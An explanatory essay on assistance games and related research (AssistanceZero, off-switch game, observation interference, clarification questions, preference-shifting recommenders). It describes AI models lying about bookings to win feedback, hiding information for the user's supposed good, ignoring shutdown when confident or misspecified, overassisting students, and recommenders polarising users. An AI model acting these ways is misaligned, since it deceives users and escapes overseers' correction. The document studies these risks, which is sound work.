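To test an assistance game as the alternative, Laidlaw and colleagues built a simplified version of Minecraft on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell contains one of ten kinds of block, counting air. At each step, the person and the assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The reward parameters θ are a complete plan of a house, which only the person can see. The plans come from houses that people had built freely in Minecraft, and Laidlaw and colleagues held some back for testing.

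Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the plan. The reward for a step is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s′ is the state after both players have acted. A correct action therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The published formula has the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes and must be a slip.) More than 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible, but houses have walls, floors and roofs, so a few blocks reveal a good deal about the rest. Some help, such as digging out the foundation, requires little knowledge of the plan. Adding the final decorations requires a lot.

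Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to more reward. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't.

An untrained assistant learns to stand still before it learns to predict the plan, because nearly every block it places is wrong. If a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. When p is 0.05, the average reward is −0.9, while standing still earns 0. The reward is also noisy, because it includes the results of the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

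Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for correct blocks got it to build about 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant that gets no credit for the person's work may have an incentive to stop her so that it can do the work itself.

### Separating prediction from action

Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess. AlphaZero plans by simulating sequences of moves, for which it has to know what each move leads to and what it is worth. In an assistance game both depend on θ, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on what she wants. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict them. Its neural network reads the history so far and has four outputs, or "heads":

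- the policy head proposes actions for the assistant;
- the value head estimates the total reward still to come;
- the reward-parameter head gives a probability for each kind of block in each cell, which serves as the belief over θ;
- the human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

AlphaZero already had the first two. To choose an action, the program runs a tree search, which repeats the following steps many times:

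1. Starting from the current history h, it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of that action so far, π is the policy head's probability for it, and N counts earlier tries. The constant c sets how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried.
2. It draws an action for the person from the human-action head and works out the new state.
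3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the belief, R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p̂(θ | h′), summed over all θ, where h′ is the new history.
4. It continues until it reaches a history that it has not tried before, takes the value head's estimate there, and uses the result to update Q for every action along the way.

The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely the assistant is to take it. Training then adjusts the policy head towards the search's choices and the value head towards the rewards that followed. It adjusts the other two heads towards the true plan and the person's actual actions. The network thus learns to predict the plan instead of computing its belief exactly with Bayes' rule. This is possible only because the training program knows every plan and can give the network the right answer, but nobody can do that for what a real user wants from her week.

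Laidlaw and colleagues ran 1,000 games with unseen houses and a simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with a memory of earlier steps | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Once trained, AssistanceZero did equally well when its policy head chose actions without search, so the search mattered during training but was not needed afterward.

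### The simulated builder

These figures depend on how closely the simulated builder resembles a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions, and compared eight user models against the recordings.

Two of the models learned to maximise reward. They finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, and they predicted people's actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but finished at most about 41% in the same time, because small mistakes accumulated. The best compromise used a tree search to pick actions that earned reward but stayed close to the imitator's. It predicted actions almost as well as the best imitator and finished 75%.

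Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and paired it with all the others. The assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst. One of these two models approximated Boltzmann rationality, which therefore failed even in a task where the builders had a clear plan and no temptation to resist.

### Sixteen real players

In the human study, 16 participants each built one house five times, with the plan shown on screen as a transparent blueprint. The first attempt was for practice. They then built the house once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an expert human, and an assistant trained by imitation, in an order that varied between participants. They did not know which assistant they had.

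On average, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. The way it handled corrections impressed them. When it had built the walls too high and a player broke one block, it removed the others at that height.

The study shows that an assistant trained in an assistance game can help real people whose goals it has never seen. It can't tell us whether assistance games produce better assistants than RLHF, because the assistant used for comparison corresponded only to the stage before RLHF. That assistant learned to predict a simulated builder's actions and then to copy the expert helper, apparently from only nine sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues left out RLHF itself because a rater can hardly judge whether one step to the left was helpful.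 But raters could have compared longer stretches of play, and an assistant trained on those judgements would have been harder to beat.

### The recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a conversational assistant this way. The messages are the actions, the conversation so far is the state, and θ is the user's intent, which the developer takes from a large collection of written task descriptions. A language model that knows the intent plays the user, perhaps after further training on real chats. The assistant sees only the messages. When the conversation ends, another language model reads the intent and judges whether the assistant achieved it. For programming, hidden tests of the finished code could replace the judge.

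Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come close to carrying this out in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They had a language model summarise the user's intent in each of many real conversations with ChatGPT. A user simulator then pursued each intent for up to five turns with a small assistant that couldn't see the intent. Two judge models that could see it then scored the conversation. The assistants in the main comparison differed only in the simulator they had trained with.

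One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user, which is the usual method. Training with it raised the assistant's average score in conversations with that same simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. This gain disappeared with real people. In a study, 283 participants wrote things such as blog posts and personal statements with the assistants over at least five turns, and they preferred the trained assistant's replies to the untrained assistant's 50.6% of the time. A second simulator had learned from the messages of real users, who are vaguer and less cooperative than the first simulator. The assistant trained with it won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. Using a larger language model made the second simulator a better training partner, but did not improve the first.

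This is good evidence that the user model can determine whether such training works at all. The evidence for the assistance objective is weaker, because every trained assistant in the main comparison had to serve a user whose intent was hidden from it. Participants also chose the reply they preferred, which measures approval, so a reply that misled them could still have won.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user, which moves the training objective further towards user approval. Assistants trained on that reward satisfied more items on a checklist for good answers than assistants trained with a separate judge, and the training needed much less computing. But Williams and colleagues' model learned to lie about bookings when its reward also came from simulated users.

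### Whether a shared reward removes the reason to deceive

Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games remove incentives for deception, because the assistant's reward depends on θ and not on anyone's feedback. In the failed booking example, suppose that getting to her destination is worth 10 to the user and turning up without a ticket is worth −5. If the assistant admits the error, she has an 80% chance of finding another ticket, so honesty is worth 8. If it claims success, she turns up without a ticket, which is worth −5. The lie might earn a thumbs-up, but that adds nothing to the assistant's reward, which is the same as hers.

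This reasoning is sound if the model of the user is correct, the prior includes her true goal, and training has solved the game. If any of these conditions fails, the assistant can deceive her.

Suppose the user model wrongly predicts that she will give up on hearing bad news, and has only a 10% chance of finding another ticket. Honesty now appears to be worth 1. If the assistant could instead say nothing and try again overnight, with a 50% chance of success, silence would be worth 2.5. Even with the right objective, the assistant would hide the error for her sake because it mispredicted her reaction.

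The second condition fails if every goal in the prior is about tickets and gives no weight to the user knowing the truth about her own plans. The assistant will then be honest only when honesty helps to get the ticket. Her complaints about being misled won't change this, because the assistant has no hypothesis under which she minds being misled for its own sake, so it will explain her anger some other way. A collection of written task descriptions seems likely to have this gap, since people who describe a task rarely add that they want the assistant to be truthful about it.

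*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains an assistant without inferring goals, so it needs no prior over them. The assistant writes whatever text is predictable, such as routine code, and leaves the real decisions to the person. This avoids errors from a wrong prior, but it also limits how much the assistant can help. In a house-building task, the same approach would mean placing only the blocks the assistant can predict with confidence. Laidlaw and colleagues built a similar assistant for comparison, and it completed about 2% of the house.

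The third condition matters because the argument describes the best possible policy, while training may produce a different one. The first PPO assistant was trained on the correct shared reward and still did nothing useful. In the recipe for language models, the reward is also only a judge's estimate. A judge that is given the user's goal of getting a ticket but sees only the conversation can't tell whether the ticket exists, so training would favour whatever convinces the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that there would be less incentive to deceive. Hidden tests for a program are a stronger safeguard because they check the code, not the assistant's description of it.

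### An assistant that hides things for the user's benefit

An assistant can meet all three conditions and still withhold information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the world. An action counts as interference if it gives the person strictly less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward.

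Some of Emmons and colleagues' results support the case for assistance games. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging first, she runs the experiment only when it will work, and the expected value rises to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas Lang and colleagues had earlier shown that RLHF can reward hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the user can observe everything the assistant can, the pair can always do as well as possible without the assistant interfering with what the user observes.

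They identify three situations in which the incentive returns:

- **The assistant knows something that it can't tell her.** A user asks which versions of a program she can install. The assistant knows which ones will work with her other software, and the best it can do is remove the rest from the list. A free and perfectly clear channel for messages would make this unnecessary, but real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.
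- **The assistant needs to learn what she prefers.** A user is choosing between two computers of the same type. By making one look like a different type, the assistant can see which type she prefers and use that knowledge in later choices on her behalf. She could simply tell it, if the two can communicate freely.
- **She makes mistakes.** A user must pick one of two settings, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much, and a summary tells her only which is better. If she follows the Boltzmann model with K = 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

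The third case depends heavily on the user model. The summary helps, regardless of its length, because people in the Boltzmann model make more mistakes when less is at stake, and she learns from the manual when little is at stake. A real person who had just read which setting was better would probably choose it either way.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If she knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions, she can infer that the versions left on the list are compatible. But few people know their assistant's policy that well. If a user believes the false label on the computer, the assistant has intentionally given her a false belief, and most people would call that deception.

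Another simulation modeled a choice among five products, in which the assistant could hide some of the information the user would otherwise see. When the assistant had no private knowledge, hiding information only did harm. The more it knew that the user didn't, the more useful hiding information became. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide everything except one product, which amounts to choosing for the user. The experiment had no human participants, but assistants that search the web and return summaries routinely make this kind of selection.

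A shared reward removes the reason to deceive a user for a good rating, but may leave reasons to mislead her for her own good. An observer would find these two kinds of deception hard to tell apart, and the assistant's explanation may not help. Williams and colleagues had a model trained on user feedback write out its reasoning before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they filter information and let users override the filtering. An operator could also forbid false statements, even when they appear to benefit the user. In the example of the two computers, the assistant would then learn slightly less about the user's preferences, which seems a minor drawback.

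### From blocks to email and calendars

Running someone's email or calendar is much harder than helping a player build a house in a game. The blueprint is complete before the game begins, and the program can score every block against it. A wrong block loses one point and either player can remove it, but an assistant can't take back a tactless email once the recipient has read it. Unlike the house, which has only one owner, every meeting also involves someone else's time.

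The largest difference is probably that a user may not know everything she wants at the start. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for assistants that work with a user, includes preferences she is willing to relax and others she discovers only when the assistant shows her something relevant. For example, she may not know that she objects to an early meeting until she sees that it clashes with the school run. An assistance game can represent a goal that the user hasn't mentioned, but by definition she knows that goal, θ, from the start.

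Some work from 2026 stays close to the original problem. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to infer a person's goal without labelled examples, and tests how well the model helps in a grid world where the person wants to bring two coloured blocks together. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the goal is one of two shapes made of blocks.

Other work studies settings closer to daily life. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* expresses intents in ordinary language and tests the assistant with a simulated user that differs from its user model, so the assistant has to cope with being somewhat wrong about the user. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests assistants that operate a phone, using requests whose missing details can be found partly in the user's past activity. *PEARL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to conflicting calendar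 invitations, where the assistant should infer a user's priorities from her earlier decisions and adapt when those priorities change.

These projects address several of the gaps, but nobody appears to have published a test in which an assistant trained on a hidden shared reward managed real people's email or calendars. Such a test would need a measure of what each user wanted that did not depend on the user's approval of the assistant's own account of its work. The blueprint served as that measure in the house-building game.

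## When an assistant should ask, act or hold back

A user tells her assistant, "Book me a table for Friday." From her calendar and email, the assistant estimates a 70% chance that she means dinner for two at her usual restaurant and a 30% chance that she means a team dinner a colleague mentioned. It can book the dinner for two now or ask her first. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the right booking is worth 10 to her.

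| Situation | Cost of a question | Cost of a wrong booking | Book now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cancellation | 1 | 2 | 9.4 | 9 |
| Small cancellation fee | 1 | 5 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Small fee, and she is in a meeting | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Large non-refundable deposit | 1 | 20 | 4 | 9 |

If her answer is reliable, asking is better whenever

c < (1 − p) · k

where c is the cost of the question, p is the probability that the likeliest reading is right, and k is the cost of a wrong booking. The assistant is equally unsure in all four rows, so a rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would get some of them wrong. There is also a case for doing nothing yet. If the deposit is large and she won't see a message until the evening, the assistant should wait, as long as the restaurants will probably still have tables by then.

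### Putting a price on a question

REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, makes this comparison for requests in ordinary language, where nobody has listed the possible intents or what each outcome is worth. A language model supplies the missing quantities:

1. The model writes several guesses at what the user means (five in one of the tests) and scores each for how well it fits the conversation. The program scales the scores to add up to one and uses them as its belief.
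2. The model drafts some questions. For each question, it takes the part of a user with each guessed intent in turn and writes the answer that this user would give.
3. After each simulated answer, the program revises the belief, drafts the action it would now take, and estimates how well that action would serve the user. It averages these estimates over the possible answers.
4. The program also estimates the value of acting at once. If the user can correct the result, this includes the expected value of a second attempt, less the cost to her of making the correction.

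The assistant asks a question when its value of information exceeds the combined penalty for the question and the answer. Vendrov and colleagues' recommender used the same measure of value to choose questions. In the question-answering test, a message carries no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets. The penalty then rises with length, and at twice the limit it cancels out the value of a perfect answer.

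Earlier methods for clarifying requests mostly assumed that the conversation ends when the assistant acts. REVOIR's fourth step takes into account that the user may usefully correct a wrong attempt. If cancellation is free, the assistant can find out whether the user wants her usual restaurant by booking it and showing her the confirmation.

A common alternative is to keep asking until uncertainty about the user's intent is low, but the assistant may then ask for irrelevant information. Suppose it thinks the dinner is equally likely to be for a birthday or an anniversary, and would book the same table for either. Asking which it is removes one bit of uncertainty, the most any yes-or-no question can remove, but doesn't affect the booking. If there is also a 10% chance that one of the guests uses a wheelchair, asking about that removes less than half a bit. It is still the better question if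 the usual restaurant is up a flight of stairs, because the answer could change where the assistant books.

### Questions and corrections in tests

One test used ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has been filmed several times. A simulated user knew which version she meant, and a language model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for assistants built on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first when the user could not correct the assistant's answer and then when she could.

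| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score | Questions (corrections allowed) | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| REVOIR, rewarded only for reducing uncertainty | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Asking until uncertainty is below a threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| Model decides for itself after reasoning | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

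The scores are close together. A model that never asked questions scored 0.49, and one that was given the right answer and only had to reword it scored 0.62. REVOIR's main advantage is that it troubles the user less for the same quality. When corrections became possible, it asked less than half as many questions, while two of the other methods asked more. The saving disappeared at the tightest word limit, where REVOIR's questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0, but with corrections the user had to step in 2.2 times.

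The second test was planning household tasks, such as making an omelette, for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of these preferences for users whose profiles were among its examples and 56% for new users. A policy fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied only about half of the preferences, so part of its lead came from seeing what other people want. It also planned with the same measure used to score it, although it had to apply that measure to inferred preferences. The penalty for asking questions was almost zero, so this is a weak test of whether REVOIR balances that penalty well.

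A language model played the user in both tests, so the results don't show how real people would react to being questioned. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and in the household test it had to ask all its questions before taking any action.

More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. It seems to have used the extra reasoning mostly to compose an answer rather than to check whether the question was clear. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered several readings at once instead of asking. When asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. With more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The scoring didn't penalise length, but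 a list is often a sensible reply to a factual question. Listing doesn't work for a task like booking a restaurant, where the assistant has to choose one.

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask when unsure in a much simpler task. A model saw three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, and had to pick that grid or ask for clarification. GPT-5-mini asked for clarification on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones. It mostly asked about items it found difficult. Without the option of asking, it had got only 71% of those items right, compared with 91% overall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked about roughly a quarter of the items, regardless of difficulty. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and its accuracy did not improve when a person answered them. A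 smaller model from the same family almost never asked. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that instructing a model to ask when unsure is not enough by itself.

### Goals that nobody listed

REVOIR can compare only the intents that its language model generates. It also assumes that the user's intent stays fixed during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its "open-universe assistance game", θ is a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies. Someone may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for 12, and mention only when asked that it can't contain dairy.

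Solving such a game exactly is intractable, so a method called GOOD approximates the solution. After each exchange, a language model proposes possible sets of goals, discards the unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In one version, the model compares the sets in pairs, and the program estimates each set's plausibility from its share of wins. The assistant then acts on the sets judged likely enough, or talks to the user about the doubtful ones.

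Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the right answer, pairwise comparison picked it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate worked about 60% of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, both methods found the right answer only about a third of the time, about as often as a model that simply answered the question. Generating the right goal may therefore be harder than recognising it. If the model misses a goal at first, GOOD can still add it later when the user says something that suggests it.

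In simulated grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of GOOD matched or outperformed assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, though it cost somewhat more to run. Language models played the users and scored the results, and picking the best of several versions afterwards makes the method look better than it is. A more practical advantage is that the goals are in plain words, so a user could read the list and cross out a mistake, although Ma and colleagues leave that kind of correction to future work.

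### Stepping in too early

An assistant that watches someone work also has to decide whether to say anything. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Assistants Overassist*, using a small language model as a simulated student. The student worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers while a second model, the teacher, read its reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send one message, which the student saw before continuing from that point. They tested four models as the teacher.

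On average, the teachers intervened on 90% of the problems, after reading only 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 intervened on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. About a quarter of the interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the reverse. Telling the teachers to intervene only if it was truly necessary made little difference.

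The same models were much more selective with hindsight. When they could see the whole attempt and whether the answer was right, they stepped in on 54% of the problems, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. So they could identify when help was unnecessary, but without hindsight they usually stepped in too early to tell.

Teo and colleagues also had 50 people act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, half of them with hindsight. Without hindsight, people stepped in on 74% of attempts and models on 94%. People typically stepped in after reading about three-quarters of the reasoning, and models after about a quarter. Models gave away the full solution in 14% of their messages and a near-complete one in 45%, compared with 5% and 30% for people. People sometimes just confirmed that the student was on the right track, which the models never did.

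The models' rush to help is easier to defend on brain teasers than elsewhere. The student solved only 14% of the full set, so a teacher who cared only about the final answer could reasonably assume that help was needed. That defence doesn't work for mathematics, where the student solved 70% alone. The defence also assumes that the student wants only the answer. In an example with invented numbers, solving a problem alone is worth 3 to a student, solving it with help is worth 1, and she has a 40% chance of solving it alone. Helping at once is then worth 1, staying silent throughout is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and waiting to help until she gets stuck is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If she had a deadline and just wanted the answer, helping at once would be best. Whether she wants to learn is therefore part of θ, and watching her work a little longer can provide evidence about it without interrupting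 her.

Teo and colleagues did not find that early help harms learning. They gave the student new problems that needed the same skills, and let it refer to its earlier attempt and the teacher's message. Its accuracy changed by between −4 and +4 percentage points, depending on the subject, and none of the changes was reliable. But this student could learn only by rereading an old transcript, so the result is little evidence about a person who practises for weeks.

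### Letting the user decide

Sometimes an assistant has a plan and must decide whether to let the user stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision. A machine is considering an action worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The machine can act without giving her a chance to stop it, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let her choose.

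Suppose the assistant has found a restaurant table that requires a deposit. It estimates an 80% chance that the booking is worth 4 to the user and a 20% chance that it is worth −6, perhaps because she has other plans.

- Booking without asking is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.
- Dropping the idea is worth 0.
- Proposing it is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2, because she will refuse if the booking would be bad for her.

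The assistant gains 1.2 by letting her decide, which equals the loss her refusal avoids. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. The machine then has no reason to disable its off switch, because it can infer from being switched off that the action was a mistake.

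The result is weaker when people make mistakes. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability e, proposing the booking is worth

3.2 · (1 − e) − 1.2 · e = 3.2 − 4.4e

which is more than 2 only if e is below about 27%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a machine whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the gain from deferring is

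Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her decision depends on what the action is worth to her, and it grows with the machine's uncertainty.

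In the calculations, a machine that was less certain than its evidence warranted deferred more and achieved less for the person, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant that asked for approval before every calendar entry would be safe but would save its user little work.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a machine that first learns about a person's preferences from what she communicates. The machine never disables the off switch if she is fully rational, but otherwise it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. A learned model that produces a single confident estimate of her preferences therefore removes the uncertainty that protects the switch.

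### When the machine stops deferring

The argument also depends on the machine's uncertainty covering the user's actual goals. Ryan Carey, in a paper on incorrigibility in assistance games, objected that errors in the reward model can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the restaurant example, suppose a programmer has left out every goal that would make the user prefer to stay at home, so the assistant is certain that the booking is worth 4. By its estimate, letting her decide is worth 4 · (1 − e), which is less than 4 if there is any chance she will make a mistake. The assistant therefore treats her refusal as a slip and books the table. More evidence won't help, because the assistant can't learn a goal that is missing from its prior.

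Another objection applies even if the reward model is correct. As the machine learns, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. If the assistant becomes 98% sure that the booking is good for her, booking without asking is worth 3.80 and letting her decide is worth 3.92 − 4.04e. It should then book without asking if her error rate, e, is above about 3%. When it was 80% sure, that threshold was 27%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their model, which assumes that the machine learns only from the person's decision. If it has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable the off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

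One reply is that a machine does someone no harm by ignoring her mistakes if it really has learned what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that an off switch is useful even if the machine knows her preferences perfectly, because she may know something it doesn't, such as that the restaurant has just closed. A designer could also model her wants as changing, as Ma and colleagues do, so that past evidence never makes the machine certain of what she wants today.

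These replies work if the machine's confidence is justified. But a machine with the wrong hypotheses can become just as confident as one with the right ones, and it can't tell from its own beliefs which it has. Carey's objection therefore makes the objection about learning much more serious. He argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works correctly, rather than that the whole prior and reward function are correct.

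For a personal assistant, fixed rules seem the right approach. An operator can make a stop command work whatever the assistant believes, and can require confirmation before the assistant spends money or deletes anything. These rules will cause some needless interruptions and will occasionally let a user stop something she would have been glad of, but these are minor problems compared with an assistant that is confidently wrong and won't stop. The rules have to be separate from the assistance objective, though, and a sufficiently capable assistant might still have a reason to work around them.

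### Steering an assistant with one action

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls a robot corrigible if the person can steer it to any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. The method does not cover shutting the robot down.

In its example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while shape B needs one beside it and one on top. Many robots infer goals by assuming that the person acts as though she were alone. If she wants A, she has to put her block beside the stack. If she wants B, either position is equally good, so such a robot expects her to choose the side half the time. When she does put her block at the side, its probability for A rises from b to

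2b / (1 + b)

If the robot initially gave A a probability b of 20%, that probability is now only 33%. The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also produces B. Whenever b is less than one-third, she cannot get A, however rationally she acts.

The proposed robot assumes that the person has considered how it will interpret her actions. If she wanted B, she would put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt about her goal, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants A. If the person is perfectly rational and reasons this way, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one action, and the pair do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The calculation is also fast, with a running time proportional to the number of goals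 multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

The guarantee covers only "action-separable" games, in which each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The game with paperclips and staples wouldn't qualify, because the person gave up 0.02 to signal what she wanted. The true goal must also be on the robot's list of possible goals.

The person also has to know the code. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% probability for A, that this is accurate, and that she chooses at random when both positions suit her. The usual robot always builds B and is right 80% of the time. The new one is always right when she wants A but only half the time when she wants B, so it is right 60% of the time overall. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* counters that its robot responds more to what people do, giving them more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. That is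 true for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her choices. A new user would do better if she could name the shape she wants, and with a conversational assistant she usually can.

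## Systems that change the preferences they serve

In an assistance game, the person's reward parameters, θ, never change. But using a feed or an assistant every day may change what someone wants, which is called an induced preference shift. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes preferences and behaviour as causes of each other, so a recommender that steers what people choose can start a feedback loop that also changes what they like.

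Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow for this by letting θ vary over time and changing the rule for what happens next to

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This gives the joint probability of the next state and the next preferences, and the system's action aₜ affects both. The same outcome can now have several values, one for each θ that could be used to evaluate it, so the designer has to decide which θ the system should serve.

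### A gain from narrower tastes

In an example with invented numbers, a user visits a feed twice. On each visit, the feed can show her either a varied mix or only celebrity gossip. At first, the mix is worth 5 to her and the gossip 3. One visit of only gossip narrows her tastes, and gossip is then worth 9 to her and the mix 1. The mix doesn't change her tastes.

| First visit, second visit | Total by her initial tastes | Total by her tastes at the time | Total by her final tastes |
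|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, mix | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mix, gossip | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Gossip, mix | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Gossip, gossip | 6 | 12 | 18 |

If we judge by her initial tastes, the feed should show the mix twice. If we judge by her tastes at the time of each visit, it should show gossip twice, because gossip loses 2 on the first visit but gains 4 on every later one. If we judge by her final tastes, gossip is better by a wider margin, and would be better even if she visited only once, because she would later value that visit at 9.

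An assistance objective doesn't prevent this. The user really enjoys the gossip on her second visit, so a system that maximised her true reward at each moment would narrow her tastes, just as one that maximised engagement might. If the system also treated θ as fixed, it would infer from her new enthusiasm that she had always liked gossip. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out how hard it is to tell whether a recommender has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the recommender has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

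Personal assistants have the same problem. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content and endorse what the assistant did, but it might have horrified her when she gave the first instruction. An assistant that can change preferences could also create users who reward bad advice, rather than just find them, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to do.

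### A recommender that learns to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested whether a recommender would discover a strategy like this on its own. In the simulation, the recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earns reward for clicks but can't see the user's probability of clicking on each source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on an article from the left-wing source and a 10% chance for each of the others. Every right-wing article she is shown makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. This rule greatly simplifies findings that seeing a lot of opposing content can polarise people further.

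Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. For roughly the first quarter of the session, the recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half these users had become more left-wing, and it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist, so it showed that user the kind of articles they already liked. It followed the same strategy with users who were not included in training.

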